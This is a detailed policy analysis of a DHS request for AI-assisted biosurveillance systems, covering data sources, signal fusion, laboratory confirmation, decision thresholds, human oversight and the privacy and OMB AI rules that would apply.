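Passenger numbers can help officials work out where an outbreak might spread, although they can't show whether anyone is ill. The Department of Homeland Security's *Air Passenger Travel Data Subscription for Biosurveillance* (2026), the June notice on NBIC's behalf, asked for weekly updates of passenger volumes worldwide, at least three years of history and forecasts at least a month ahead. NBIC also wants layover data, because someone from an affected region may reach the United States on a flight from an unaffected country.

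Suppose 5,000 people a week fly from an affected region to Atlanta and 500 fly to Denver. If 1 in 10,000 is infected, an infected traveler would arrive in Atlanta about every two weeks and in Denver about every 20 weeks, on average. The passenger data show that Atlanta's risk is ten times Denver's. But the timing depends on the infection rate, which has to come from another source and is often very uncertain early in an outbreak.

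Three years of history would help NBIC recognise ordinary holiday peaks, but a weekly update could be too slow if airlines suddenly cancel flights. DHS asks in the notice whether the data include cancellations and rebookings.

NBIC already had access to Customs and Border Protection's flight and cargo data by November 2023, according to a GAO review of the centre published that month. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, NBIC and CDC used passenger data to inform decisions about travel restrictions and airport screening. Customs data presumably cover mostly trips to and from the United States, which would explain why NBIC is looking for a global product.

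The June notice is much more specific than the biosurveillance RFI. It asks how complete the data are, how often the company updates them and whether NBIC may share them with other agencies. DHS could usefully ask the same questions about every data source in the RFI.

### H5N1 in dairy cattle

The spread of H5N1 bird flu in American dairy herds shows how late a warning from farms can come. Genetic studies suggest that the virus passed from birds to cattle in Texas in December 2023, according to *A mathematical model of H5N1 influenza transmission in US dairy cattle*. In February 2024, farms in Texas, New Mexico and Kansas began to report an unidentified illness. Cows ate less and produced less milk, which was thick and discoloured. *Dairy cows inoculated with highly pathogenic avian influenza virus H5N1* reports that government laboratories confirmed H5N1 on 25 March.

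The virus had therefore spread for about three months. For at least the last few weeks, farmers knew something was wrong but not what. Nobody had previously identified influenza A spreading among American cattle, so vets had little reason to test for it. Software that detected falling milk production might have revealed the problem sooner, but it wouldn't have identified the virus.

The number of reported herds was also a poor measure of the outbreak's size. According to *Screening of retail milk in Ontario for the presence of influenza A*, scientists found the virus's genetic material in pasteurised milk from shops across the country in late April 2024, which suggested that infections were much more widespread than previously believed. By 18 May 2025, the Department of Agriculture had confirmed 981 infected herds in 16 states, 762 of them in California, according to *Risk posed by the HPAI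 virus H5N1*. *Adaptation and Outbreak of Highly Pathogenic Avian Influenza in Dairy Cattle* cites a model that put the true number of infected herds at about four times the reported total.

The main improvement since then has been routine testing. The Department of Agriculture's National Milk Testing Strategy found new introductions from wildlife in Nevada and Arizona in early 2025 and in Wisconsin that December, according to *Isolation and characterization of a clade 2.3.4.4b genotype D1.1 H5N1 virus*. The affected Wisconsin herd had no visible illness and no drop in milk production, so its owner had nothing unusual to report and software tracking milk production would have missed the infection. The milk test detected it, though probably several weeks after it began.

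Farmers also have financial reasons not to share data. Experts told GAO that dairy farmers may fear losing customers if people learn their animals are infected. When bird flu reaches a poultry farm, the Department of Agriculture pays for the birds it destroys but not for those that die of the disease, which rewards early reporting. The experts suggested extending these payments to dairy farms, though they acknowledged that paying for cattle could cost far more. They also suggested letting farms report anonymously or in aggregate. Either change might improve farm surveillance more than a better algorithm would.

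Wildlife data are even weaker. *Pandemic risk stemming from the bovine H5N1 outbreak* notes that there was little surveillance of wild animals near the first affected farms, so researchers still can't tell how the virus reached the cows.

### Supply chains

There is limited evidence that supply-chain data can reveal an outbreak. DHS doesn't define "supply-chain indicators" in the RFI. The term could cover medicine sales, animal feed deliveries or food contamination, each of which would require a very different system.

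The retail milk tests come closest to a success, because they revealed infections that farm reports had missed. But the scientists found viral genetic material in the milk, not an unusual pattern in orders or deliveries. They also knew what to look for, because laboratories had confirmed H5N1 in cattle a month earlier.

In an outbreak, medicine sales could rise before people see a doctor. They could also rise because of a discount, a shortage at a competitor or news reports about a disease abroad. Shops and distributors hold the sales records and may consider them commercially sensitive. Until a vendor can show how such data performed in past outbreaks, DHS should treat supply-chain signals as a subject for research.

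### How much a second signal adds

Suppose officials think there is a 1 in 100,000 chance that a serious outbreak has begun in a city this week. A signal that is 100 times more probable in an outbreak than otherwise (a likelihood ratio of 100) raises that to about 0.1%. A second, independent signal with the same ratio raises it to about 9%:

1/99,999 × 100 × 100 ≈ 0.1, and 0.1 ÷ 1.1 ≈ 9%

The first calculation gives the odds, and the second converts them into a probability. A 9% chance of a serious outbreak would probably justify urgent checks.

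But suppose the two signals are a rise in hospital visits for breathing problems and a rise in emergency calls for the same complaint. Each could have a likelihood ratio of 100 by itself. For example, the call signal might appear in 80% of real outbreaks and only 0.8% of ordinary weeks. But wildfire smoke would cause both signals, so among ordinary weeks when hospital visits have already risen, the call signal might appear 40% of the time. If it still appears in 80% of real outbreaks, its likelihood ratio falls to 80 ÷ 40, or 2. The combined ratio is then 100 × 2, or 200, and the probability of an outbreak is about 0.2%.

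Software that treated these signals as independent would report a probability of 9%, leading officials to expect roughly one in 11 such alarms to be real when the true figure would be one in 500.

Combining data sources is most useful when their false alarms have different causes. For example, smoke can increase hospital visits and laboratory contamination can produce a false positive for viral RNA in wastewater, but neither affects both sources. Adding medicine sales to a system that already tracks news reports may help less, because the news can influence sales.

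DHS lists "cross-domain signal correlation" among the capabilities it wants. Two sources whose signals rise together in an outbreak can be useful, but if they also rise together in ordinary weeks, the second adds little. A vendor should report how often its sources raise false alarms at the same time. Measuring this requires data from a long period when all the sources were running.

### Combining alerts, scores or raw data

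The simplest way to combine sources is for each owner to send an alert when its data pass a threshold. This reveals little private information but discards signals just below the threshold. If the threshold is three standard deviations above normal and two sources each reach 2.5, neither owner will send an alert.

If the owners send their scores instead, a central system can add them. For two independent sources, it divides the total by the square root of two, which here gives a combined score of about 3.5, enough for an alarm. But if the sources have a correlation of 0.8 in ordinary weeks, the correct combined score is only about 2.6, so the system needs the correlation to avoid a false alarm.

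Raw data allow the most detailed analysis. An investigator could check whether several influenza patients work at the same infected dairy, which neither the hospital's score nor the farm's would show. But this may require linking records about named people, which raises legal questions that sharing only alerts or scores mostly avoids.

Using more sources can also produce more false alarms. Suppose each of the 13 sources in the RFI falsely signals on 1% of days, independently of the others. A system that raises an alarm when any source signals will produce about 45 false alarms a year. One that requires two signals on the same day will produce fewer than three. But real signals rarely arrive together. BA.3.2 appeared at an airport more than four months before it appeared in city wastewater, so a system that required both signals within a week would have missed the early warning. The vendor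 has to decide how long a signal should count, and a longer period makes it more likely that false signals will coincide.

CDC already combines farm and hospital data in a simpler way. According to GAO, officials used the locations of infected cattle herds to decide where to look for unusual influenza activity in emergency departments. When they found some, they asked state or local authorities to investigate. Knowing about an infected herd raises the starting probability for that area. If it rises from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, one hospital signal with a likelihood ratio of 100 then raises it to about 9%. This method requires only a reliable list of infected herds and someone to check the hospital data.

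### Pooling the data or leaving them with their owners

A central system copies all the data into one database. In a federated system, as GAO defines it, each organisation stores and controls its own data but can share them with others, usually through a cloud platform. In federated analysis, the owners can run the calculations themselves and share only the results.

For example, ten states could each send the number of influenza visits they recorded and the number they expected. Adding these gives the same national totals as pooling every patient's record. But a central analyst couldn't tell whether two states had counted the same patient. To investigate an unexpected pattern, the analyst would have to ask all ten states to run a new calculation. Small totals can also reveal private information. In a county with only one dairy, a count of infected herds identifies the farm.

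In discussions for GAO's 2026 report, held in April and May 2025, 18 experts suggested that the government develop a federated platform for human, animal and environmental data. GAO did not assess or endorse the idea. The experts thought the platform could ease local governments' worries about privacy and control, but said that agencies would also need common standards. For example, if one state counts confirmed influenza cases and another counts every patient with a cough, their combined total would be misleading wherever the data are stored.

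Progress has been slow. CDC has defined a minimum set of emergency data for four types of health records, including emergency department visits and laboratory tests. But several of GAO's 2022 recommendations on building the national near-real-time network required by law were still open in June 2026. The experts also worried that CDC's modernisation programme overburdens local health departments with limited staff and money. Federated analysis could add to that burden because each data owner has to maintain compatible software.

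Federation looks better for hospital and farm records, whose owners have strong reasons to keep control of them. Commercial passenger data are easier to pool because NBIC can buy them with permission to share. DHS uses both "federated data fusion" and "federated analytics" in the RFI without defining either, so vendors should say exactly what leaves each owner's system.

### NBIC's record

DHS has been trying to combine biological data since 2007, when Congress created NBIC to bring together information on people, animals, plants, food and the environment. The law requires partner agencies to use their "best efforts" to contribute, but NBIC can't direct their activities or funding.

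When GAO reviewed NBIC in 2023, much of the centre's information came from public sources. Its Biofeeds software collected and sorted about 15,000 articles a day from news organisations, government websites and other sources. The articles are useful for following outbreaks abroad, but their number overstates the amount of evidence, since many may repeat one health ministry's announcement.

NBIC also bought ambulance records. The Department of the Interior sent it wildlife reports, and the Department of Veterans Affairs sent it aggregated medical data. NBIC could not get the raw data that states send to CDC, because CDC's agreements with the states bar CDC from sharing it. CDC officials said renegotiating each agreement would be impractical, so NBIC used figures from CDC's public websites. A new AI system at DHS would face the same restriction.

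The centre had only six federal employees and about 30 contractors in April 2023. Only three agencies had assigned liaison staff to it, although NBIC counted 16 federal partners. Its planned data platform, the Biosurveillance Ecosystem, was behind schedule, and only the communication tools were working by June 2023. S&T, the directorate behind the RFI, had helped NBIC award a new contract for the platform that winter, so it has some experience of these problems.

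In NBIC's 2023 survey, 94% of respondents said its products were correct and reliable, and 52% said they had first learned of an emerging event from an NBIC product. But only 148 of 1,522 recipients responded, and about half of those worked for DHS. GAO also interviewed officials from 12 agencies. Four agencies didn't rely on NBIC as a key source, and officials from three of those four said they often knew about events before NBIC reported them.

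These opinions are useful, but they don't measure how many outbreaks NBIC missed or how much earlier its warnings arrived. GAO found that the numerical measures in NBIC's five-year strategy had no targets. DHS issued the strategy in 2019 but didn't complete the first annual plan for carrying it out until March 2023, six months before the end of the period the plan covered.

Some of this has improved. GAO closed its only recommendation after DHS produced a strategy for 2025–2029 and a plan with milestones and deadlines. NBIC's funding has risen from about $16 million a year in 2022 and 2023 to $24.0 million in 2026. For the 2026 report, DHS told GAO that NBIC was developing a new data platform called INSiGHT and planned to give state and local governments access to a new version of Biofeeds.

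GAO's experts said that no central body can direct surveillance across federal agencies, and they suggested creating a leadership group for human and animal health. An existing federal unit had planned a working group on shared surveillance needs but paused it to deal with the New World screwworm.

### The World Cup operations centre

Georgetown University and MedStar Health made a faster attempt at the same task with their operations centre for the 2026 World Cup, which began work on 1 June, ten days before the first match. Pacific Disaster Center, which supplied the software, reports in *Safeguarding the Beautiful Game* (2026) that the centre combined health and wastewater data from all 16 host cities. The centre drew on more than 30 partners and sent daily reports to DHS, the White House and the Department of Health and Human Services, according to Sports Illustrated's *Why the U.S. Is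 Unprepared for a Potential Public Health Outbreak* (2026). DHS was receiving these reports while it was asking industry how to produce combined biosurveillance reports.

Georgetown University's *Health Security Operations Center* (2026) reports 68 briefings, 34 situation reports and more than 1,200 recipients. That is respectable output for a centre set up in May, and it suggests that outside organisations can assemble useful data quickly when partners want to cooperate. But the summary doesn't include a false-alarm rate or how many days of warning the centre provided. Its list of press coverage includes a MedPage Today headline from 18 June, "Reddit Chatter Signaled Virus Surge in World Cup Host City", but one success can't show how often online chatter is wrong.

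Georgetown has kept the situation reports in a repository. DHS could compare their dates with when local health departments first learned of each event, and count the false alarms. That would be a cheap way to find out how much combining the data had helped before paying for a larger system.

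## Confirming an alarm and deciding whether to act

A signal from hospitals, sewers or airports gives officials only the probability of a threat, so they usually want a second test, and often a third, before they close a station or hand out antibiotics. DHS wants that testing to be faster and closer to where the first signal appeared.

### From a positive filter to a decision

BioWatch has the best-documented procedure for handling an alarm. Smole described it in *The BioWatch Program* (2014), drawing on experience running part of Massachusetts's public health laboratory. After the second round of PCR, the laboratory director checks the test's controls, looks for contamination or faulty chemicals, and can ask CDC for a second opinion. The director then signs off on the result, so a named professional is responsible for it.

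| Step | Time | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| First conference call | Within 2 hours of the signed result | Local advisory committee, followed by a national call |
| Computer model of where the release began and spread | 6 to 8 hours | National laboratories, on request |
| Growing the organism from new samples to see if it is alive | A further 24 to 72 hours | Public health laboratories |
| Starting treatment | No fixed time | State and local officials, with federal help |

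On the call, officials hear how many collectors tested positive, where they are, what the weather was, and how many PCR cycles it took for the signal to appear (fewer cycles mean more DNA). They also ask whether the organism lives naturally in the area and whether doctors or vets have seen cases. In Denver in 2015, local, state and federal officials used such a call to compare the tularaemia detections with medical data, according to DHS testimony to the House Committee on Homeland Security.

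State and local officials hold most public-health powers, and a local health official usually chairs the committee. The federal government contributes modelling, laboratory help, a criminal investigation and drugs from the national stockpile. Smole wrote that no two of the 30-odd BioWatch areas work exactly alike, so a vendor can't assume one response plan will suit them all. States can also set their own rules for automated detectors. The New York State Department of Health (2010) required each facility with one to agree a response plan with health and safety authorities, and kept the power to decide whether a result needed confirmation. In such a state, DHS couldn't eliminate laboratory confirmation just by buying a better detector.

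### The Laboratory Response Network

Most confirmation happens in the Laboratory Response Network, which CDC, the FBI and the Association of Public Health Laboratories (APHL) founded in 1999. Hospital laboratories, called sentinel laboratories, try to rule out dangerous organisms and refer any they can't rule out. Public health laboratories then run tests that CDC has helped develop and check. CDC (2024) counts more than 120 state and local members and says that 84% of Americans live within 100 miles of one. According to the University of Iowa (2026), fourteen have an advanced designation, which means they can handle a sudden rise in testing and help improve the tests. Membership is voluntary, but members must report their results and take regular proficiency tests, as CDC's *Laboratory Response Network* (2025) explains.

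CDC says the network can identify a threat "within hours", which is probably fair for a first result. The Wisconsin State Laboratory of Hygiene (2026) told hospitals to expect results from its emergency PCR test on patients' blood in one to three days, though negative and presumptive positive results usually come the same day. A vendor that compares its product with "the laboratory" should say which of these times it is using.

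The network can handle a few suspicious samples more easily than a large number. APHL's *2024 All-hazards Laboratory Preparedness Survey Summary Data Report* (2026) covers 54 state and large local laboratories for the year to June 2024. Nearly all could arrange sample transport at any hour. But 15 lacked the staff to keep up routine testing during a surge, and of the 50 that reported whether they had tested their surge plans that year, 36 had not. An anthrax attack could produce thousands of samples within days. Excluding BioWatch filters, the laboratories accepted about 12,000 clinical and environmental samples through their preparedness systems in the whole year, or roughly four a week each.

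Faster laboratory processing might save more time in a real emergency than a new field device. After an anthrax release, laboratories use PCR to look for the bacterium's DNA on surface samples and then test whether any spores are alive. The standard method for washing spores from sampling sponges, which dates from 2011, handles one sponge at a time. *The Integrated Consortium of Laboratory Networks Newsletter* (2026) reports that federal researchers can now process 12 at once and recover about as many spores, although the new method still needs full validation.

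Federal backup testing became less certain in 2026. In April, CDC paused testing for more than two dozen infectious diseases during what it called a routine review, according to Hooper Lundy's *CDC Testing Pause Shifts Responsibility to Clinical Labs* (2026). The Oregon State Public Health Laboratory (2026) told its clients in June that Oregon clinicians seldom requested most of the paused or discontinued tests. Their loss may therefore matter little in everyday medicine, but a laboratory might need a rarely ordered test to investigate an unusual alarm. Wider's *CDC Testing Pause Puts Clinical Labs at the Center of Public Health* (2026) noted that the work was moving to state, local and commercial laboratories, many of which already struggle with staffing and infrastructure.

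### Confirmation in the field

DHS asks vendors how they would "reduce or eliminate centralized laboratory dependency" and whether validation can happen autonomously. It also wants field equipment to determine whether the organism carries markers of virulence, which drugs work against it, and which known strains it is related to. Smole's account suggests that identifying the species is more urgent than tracing the exact strain. Officials need to know early whether they have a dangerous species or a harmless relative, because that affects who needs treatment. Tracing the strain helps investigators find the source but may not change the immediate medical response.

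| Option | Time | Skill needed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portable PCR and similar tests | Often under an hour once the sample is ready | Low to moderate, but preparing the sample can be difficult | Found between about 50% and 100% of infected samples in the two studies below |
| Portable sequencing | Several hours to several days | High, especially for analysis | Can distinguish strains, but depends on the sample and reference data |
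| Mobile laboratory | Similar to a fixed laboratory, plus travel and setting up | High: a trained crew | Depends on the tests and controls it carries |

The most encouraging recent result comes from an mpox outbreak in Sierra Leone. *Rapid development and field evaluation of a portable CRISPR-based assay for Mpox* (Gopal, Abay and colleagues, 2026) describes a portable test that glows when it detects a stretch of viral DNA chosen with an AI design tool. The test agreed with laboratory PCR on all 56 patient samples, 45 positive and 11 negative. Positive results appeared after an average of 11.4 minutes, or 27.9 minutes for swabs that staff had treated only with a simple chemical.

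The 11.4 minutes doesn't include extracting the DNA, and the researchers tried the simpler method on only 16 samples. They ran each extracted sample three times and took the majority result. Two of the 11 negative samples gave one false positive each, so 2 of the 33 runs on negative samples were wrong. A first responder who ran the test only once should expect somewhat lower accuracy than the reported figure.

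*Comparison of Two Field Deployable PCR Platforms for SARS-CoV-2 and Influenza* (Bouamar, Reed and colleagues, 2025) reports much weaker results from two portable machines. On 394 nasal swabs that certified laboratories had already tested, one machine detected 88% of the COVID-19 infections but only about 50% of the influenza infections. The other detected 72% and 81%, respectively. Freezing and shipping the swabs may have lowered these figures, but the researchers extracted the viral RNA with laboratory equipment, which a field team would have to replace. A negative influenza result from a machine that misses about half of infections is weak grounds for cancelling an alarm.

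Practice also affects speed. In *Oligonucleotide Ligation Assay (OLA)-Simple*, a study of an HIV drug-resistance test in Kenya, 6 of 12 operators needed seven hours or more for their first run. On later runs, 8 of the 12 finished in four or five hours. BioWatch-type alarms are rare, so the people who confirm them might never have done more than a few runs. DHS asks how much training an operator needs, but it should also ask how often the operator must practise.

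Portable sequencing can save a lot of time where the alternative is shipping samples abroad. Global Health NOW's *Frontline Genomics* (2026) reports that during the 2014 Ebola outbreak, sending samples from Guinea to Paris to confirm a case could take weeks, whereas a Nigerian team with a portable sequencer later confirmed a suspected case in three days. The gain would be smaller in an American city with a network laboratory nearby. Sequencing also takes training. The Global Health Network's *Training Report on Sequencing in a Mobile Lab* (2025) describes a week-long course in Dar es Salaam.

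National Guard teams already have mobile laboratories for this work and kept them on standby at the 2026 World Cup to identify suspicious substances on site, as EIN Presswire's *Equipped with CBRN IEW Capabilities, National Guard Secures Multiple U.S. Stadiums* reports. A vendor offering a mobile system should compare it with those laboratories as well as with a distant one.

### A false negative in Congo

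The 2026 Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of Congo shows the risk of relying on a quick local test. On 30 April, a laboratory in Bunia tested its first samples on GeneXpert, an automated PCR machine, and got negative results. The machine's cartridges were made for the Zaire species of Ebola, but the patients had the Bundibugyo species. According to a Reuters account in MyJoyOnline's *Congo*, the laboratory set the samples aside instead of sending them for further investigation.

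The samples that eventually reached the national laboratory in Kinshasa were too warm and too small, which limited how many tests scientists could run. Eight of the 13 samples tested positive, and officials confirmed the outbreak on 14 May, according to allAfrica's *Congo-Kinshasa*. By 6 October, the country had recorded 8,728 confirmed cases and 4,205 deaths, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026).

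WXXI News' *Ebola testing has improved in DRC, but still isn't nearly enough* (2026) seems too harsh in attributing a month's delay to the machine, since the wrong test can account for at most about two weeks of it. The first documented cases date from 15 April, and about half of the delay had passed before anyone ran a test. People in the affected area had also been slow to report deaths.

By June, local laboratories had portable machines that could detect the species causing the outbreak, and a technician in Bunia reported results within 1 to 12 hours of a sample's arrival. WHO (2026) approved the first test for that species for emergency use on 2 July, seven weeks after the outbreak was confirmed.

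The machine worked as designed, and the mistake was to treat "negative for Zaire" as "not Ebola". A field device should display "negative for Zaire", and its operators need a rule for sending unexplained severe cases to a laboratory that can look for a wider range of pathogens.

### When the probability is high enough

Officials can't wait for certainty if the delay would cause deaths. A simple calculation shows how sure they need to be before acting. The figures here are illustrative, not estimates for any real attack.

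Suppose a response costs $20 million and would avert $2 billion in losses if the attack is real. If the probability of a real attack is *p*, responding averts an average of *p* × $2 billion. It therefore pays when:

*p* > cost of acting ÷ loss averted = $20 million ÷ $2 billion = 1%

About 0.25% of alarms from the hypothetical 100-site network described earlier are real. Responding to an alarm would avert an average of $5 million in losses, well below the $20 million cost of the response.

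Suppose a confirmatory test is positive, with a likelihood ratio of 50. The odds of an attack rise from about 0.0025 to 0.125, a probability of about 11%. Responding would avert an average of about $223 million in losses, so officials should act even though they would find no attack about eight times in nine.

The test would need a likelihood ratio of only about 4 to reach the 1% threshold, but small field studies may not establish that. The mpox test was evaluated on 11 negative samples, and the lower end of its 95% confidence range for specificity was 74%. Combined with the lower end for sensitivity, 92%, that gives a likelihood ratio of about 3.6. A ratio of 50 requires a specificity of roughly 98%. To show with 95% confidence that specificity is at least that high, a vendor would need to test about 150 negative samples without a false positive. Those samples should include material that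 has already caused false positives on the first test, such as the harmless relatives that set off BioWatch's alarms.

Delay changes the calculation too. Suppose a definitive laboratory result would arrive late enough to halve the loss averted, from $2 billion to $1 billion. The average net benefit of each choice, ignoring the cost of the test, would be:

| Probability of a real attack | Respond now | Wait for the laboratory |
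|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | −$15 million | +$2.5 million |
| 11% | +$203 million | +$109 million |

Officials should wait at 0.25%, but at 11% they should respond while the laboratory continues its work. The best argument for field confirmation is that a fairly good test that takes an hour can be more useful than a perfect one that takes three days.

Officials can also take steps that cost less than a full response. If extra sampling costs $100,000 and could help avert $100 million in losses, the threshold for ordering it is 0.1%, so even the original alarm would justify it. BioWatch committees can order more sampling, change filters every 6 to 12 hours instead of every 24, or look more closely at hospital data before deciding on mass treatment.

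Estimating the loss averted is the hard part. The National Academies noted that the benefit of treatment after a BioWatch alarm depends on the agent, the dose, the time since exposure, and whether officials can work out who was exposed and get drugs to them. If a response could avert only $200 million, the threshold in the example would rise to 10%. Testing whether drugs work against the organism can therefore change the decision even when everyone agrees that the attack is real.

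### Preserving evidence

An attack is also a crime, so DHS asks for systems that can maintain a chain of custody, a record of who collected a sample, who has held it since, and what each person did to it. Without one, a defence lawyer could argue that someone had contaminated or switched the sample. BioWatch laboratories alert the FBI's local coordinator early in the process. For a known incident or threat, CDC's *Interim Recommended Notification Procedures for Local and State Public Health Department Leaders*, now archived, told local health officers to notify the FBI and police first, then the state health department, which would inform CDC.

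Field testing can conflict with this aim. Chemicals that break an organism open to release its DNA also prevent a laboratory from growing the organism from that part of the sample. A device that uses the whole sample may leave nothing to culture or for investigators to compare with a suspect's materials. Smole recommended that automated detectors save part of each sample for other tests. The tiny quantities that reached Kinshasa show why the amount matters. A vendor should say how much of the sample its device uses, how it seals and stores the rest, and whether it keeps the raw instrument data and software version with the result.

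### What people need to see

DHS lists "human-in-the-loop alerting" among its interests and asks how a product communicates uncertainty. A human reviewer is useful only if they have the information, time and authority to overrule the system.

Smole argued that a laboratory official can't judge an alarm from a "red light/green light" result alone. The official also needs the measurement, the alarm threshold, the positive and negative controls, and the machine's past performance in similar conditions, including its reaction to pollen or brake dust. Explainable AI should make this evidence easier to find. A fluent explanation of why the software raised the alarm is less useful if the official can't check it against the readings.

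A single confidence score can also mislead. The display should show the probability that the DNA is present and the probability of an attack separately, and list the assumptions behind the second.

At the Bunia laboratory, people trusted an automated result too much, whereas health authorities came to disregard BioWatch alerts after years of false alarms. Such alert fatigue is hard to spot from a reviewer's accuracy alone. If 1 alarm in 400 is real, someone who dismisses every alarm without reading it will be right 99.75% of the time. Managers could instead add realistic test alarms to the queue and count how many the reviewers catch. They could also include cases where the software is wrong, and ask reviewers to record their own judgement before they see its recommendation.

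The case for autonomous confirmation is strongest in places such as subways and airports. Smole wrote that a result within four hours would be much more useful there, because exposed people quickly disperse and become hard to find. A machine also works at night, when BioWatch areas have found it harder to gather officials for a call. Current AI could probably check controls and measurements faster than a laboratory director, and perhaps more consistently.

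Smole knew of no precedent for public health laboratories accepting a remote machine's result as final. The nearest example was the US Postal Service's automated detection system, but a laboratory still had to confirm a positive cartridge. Better software in the device can't use a different method, grow the organism or test drugs against it, as a laboratory can.

It would be sensible to let the machine take inexpensive, reversible steps on its own, such as repeating the test, saving a sample, calling a courier and sending the full data to the laboratory director's phone. The director could then review the result in minutes without waiting for the sample to arrive. Officials should still decide on mass treatment and public warnings, and they can do so before the final laboratory result if the alarm is likely enough to be real. DHS would do better to ask vendors how they would reduce dependence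 on central laboratories than how they would eliminate it.

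## Privacy, legal authority and oversight

Many of the data sources DHS lists in its request are records about people, including clinical, mobility, border, travel and emergency-call data. DHS asks vendors what cybersecurity protections their products have, but none of its 32 questions mentions privacy, civil liberties or the legal authority to collect the data. Cybersecurity helps keep outsiders from stealing data but doesn't determine what authorised staff may use it for. Limits on that use are important because DHS also arrests and deports people.

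### Whether it was too early to ask

The innocent explanation is that market research comes before a privacy review. DHS hasn't chosen a product or promised to buy one, so it has no system to review. S&T has also tied a review to the testing stage before. In DHS's *Privacy Impact Assessment* for an older infrastructure-protection research project, S&T said it was conducting the review because it would demonstrate a 360-degree video system in a public area of New York.

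DHS says it may use answers to the request for "architecture development, requirements analysis, and future acquisition planning activities". A system's architecture largely determines how much personal data it needs. One company might copy every patient's record into a central database, while another collects only daily totals. Both could answer all 32 questions well, and DHS would have little basis for preferring the design that needs only totals.

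In DHS's guidance, *Privacy Impact Assessments* (2010), its chief privacy officer described the assessments as a way to evaluate risks from the beginning. DHS did raise privacy in another recent request, when it asked industry in April 2026 about a health-record system for its roughly 200,000 civilian employees (DHS, 2026). The published summary lists data privacy and compliance with HIPAA, the main federal health-privacy law, among the requirements. DHS had a much clearer idea of that product, so its requirements were easier to state.

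The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, found that agencies and vendors struggle to tell when during a purchase they should assess an AI system's risks.

DHS made a mistake by not asking what personal data each product needs. Asking would have taken almost no effort, and the answers would have helped DHS compare designs. The omission probably broke no rule, and it doesn't show that DHS plans to misuse anyone's data.

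### The privacy laws

Four federal laws matter most for a system that DHS actually builds.

| Law | When it applies | Main requirement | Important limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| NBIC's founding statute | NBIC builds systems with partner agencies | Use as little patient data as necessary | May not cover a system that another office runs |
| Privacy Act of 1974 | An agency looks up records by name or another personal identifier | Publish a notice and limit disclosure | Staff of the same agency may see records they need for their duties |
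| E-Government Act of 2002 | An agency develops or buys technology that handles identifiable information | Assess the privacy risks first | The agency reviews its own plans |
| HIPAA | Hospitals, doctors, insurers or their contractors disclose patient information | Get consent or use a listed exception | Generally doesn't bind whoever receives the data |

NBIC's statute, in *Title 6—Domestic Security* of the U.S. Code, gives the strongest legal support for raising privacy early. Congress told the centre to seek private data that would fill critical gaps. It also told the centre to work with its partner agencies on systems that use the minimum patient data necessary, to consider privacy "at all stages of development", and to keep the department's Privacy Officer informed. These duties belong to NBIC, but S&T issued the RFI and named no operator, so the duties might not apply if FEMA or Customs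 and Border Protection ran the system.

The statute is also out of date because it directs the Secretary to run NBIC through the head of the CWMD Office, which has been dissolved. PolicyRisk's *Title 6, Domestic Security*, a later copy of the law, still has that wording. The mandate presumably survives because the duty to run NBIC belongs to the Secretary, but Congress should specify which official is now responsible for the privacy requirements.

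The Privacy Act gives limited protection to records within DHS. Since 2007, the department has treated all its components as one agency for sharing information. The Office of Health Security could therefore give a patient's record to immigration officers without violating the Act's disclosure rule, if the officers needed it for their duties. The Act protects citizens and permanent residents, but generally not other foreign nationals. It may not apply to data that staff search only by place and date, even if those data could identify someone.

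A privacy impact assessment publicly describes what a system does with personal information. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) has published one for BioSense, CDC's syndromic surveillance system. An assessment makes misuse easier to spot, but an agency can approve its own assessment and proceed with the system.

HIPAA lets hospitals give patient information, without consent, to a public health authority that the law authorises to collect it for disease control. Hospitals may refuse, and DHS has no general power to make them report diseases, since that power lies mostly with the states. The Office of Health Security, as the department's public health authority, would have a better claim to this exception than S&T, but DHS would still have to identify the law that authorises the collection. HIPAA generally does not cover phone companies and data brokers, which hold much of the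 country's mobility data.

### Whether the system would count as high-impact AI

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issues the White House's rules on federal AI. Its main memorandum, M-25-21, replaced the Biden administration's version in April 2025 and was still in force in August 2026, when the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) told agencies how to apply it to hiring.

In that memorandum, OMB requires extra safeguards for "high-impact" AI, whose output serves as a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect, for example, civil liberties, privacy, health, public safety or critical infrastructure. OMB also lists uses it presumes to be high-impact. The list includes emergency services, food safety, patient diagnosis, the "use of hazardous chemicals or biological agents" and tracking people's physical location for law enforcement, but not disease surveillance. An official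 who thinks a listed use doesn't meet the definition must explain why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer.

Whether a biosurveillance tool qualifies depends on how officials use its output. A chart that helps an epidemiologist decide which hospital to call probably wouldn't qualify, but software that closed a railway station by itself almost certainly would.

The difficult case is when an official acts after the software raises an alarm. According to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring*, OPM thinks AI generally isn't a principal basis for a decision if an official independently reviews the data and the reasoning. MeriTalk's *OPM Tells Agencies to Expand AI Across Federal Hiring* adds that the use is high-impact if officials approve the output without that review.

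OPM's reasoning about hiring would also fit biosurveillance fairly well. If a public health laboratory confirms each alarm before officials act, DHS could reasonably argue that the laboratory result is the basis for the decision. DHS asks whether products can confirm their own alarms. If they do, that argument is much weaker. A vendor that promises to eliminate laboratory confirmation therefore makes it more likely that the high-impact rules apply.

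Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group, told FedScoop that a tool can strongly affect an outcome and still fall outside the category. This is a fair criticism. For example, if software sends health inspectors to one neighbourhood and not another, it has determined where they look, even if people make every later decision.

If DHS classified the system as high-impact, the department would have to test it before deployment, monitor it, train its operators and provide human oversight. The department would also have to assess the system's effects on privacy and civil liberties and have someone outside the development team review that assessment. Since April 2026, agencies have had to stop using high-impact AI that doesn't meet these requirements, unless it has a waiver or qualifies as a pilot.

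The exemption for pilots matters most here, because S&T develops prototypes. A pilot must be limited in scale and duration, the chief AI officer must certify it, and people must be able to opt out "when possible". Travellers can decline a nasal swab, but it isn't practical to exclude individual residents from sampling of a city's sewage. The chief AI officer can also waive a requirement that would increase risk overall or seriously impede critical operations, but must generally publish a summary of the reasons. These safeguards don't bind intelligence agencies, including DHS's Office of Intelligence and Analysis.

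DHS would probably have to list the project in its public inventory of AI uses. According to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, agencies can generally leave out basic and applied research unless it is meant to produce something for their own use, as S&T's research would be.

A separate memorandum, OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), covers federal purchases of AI. It exempts common commercial products in which AI is a minor part, such as a word processor, but wouldn't exempt a specialised outbreak detector built around AI.

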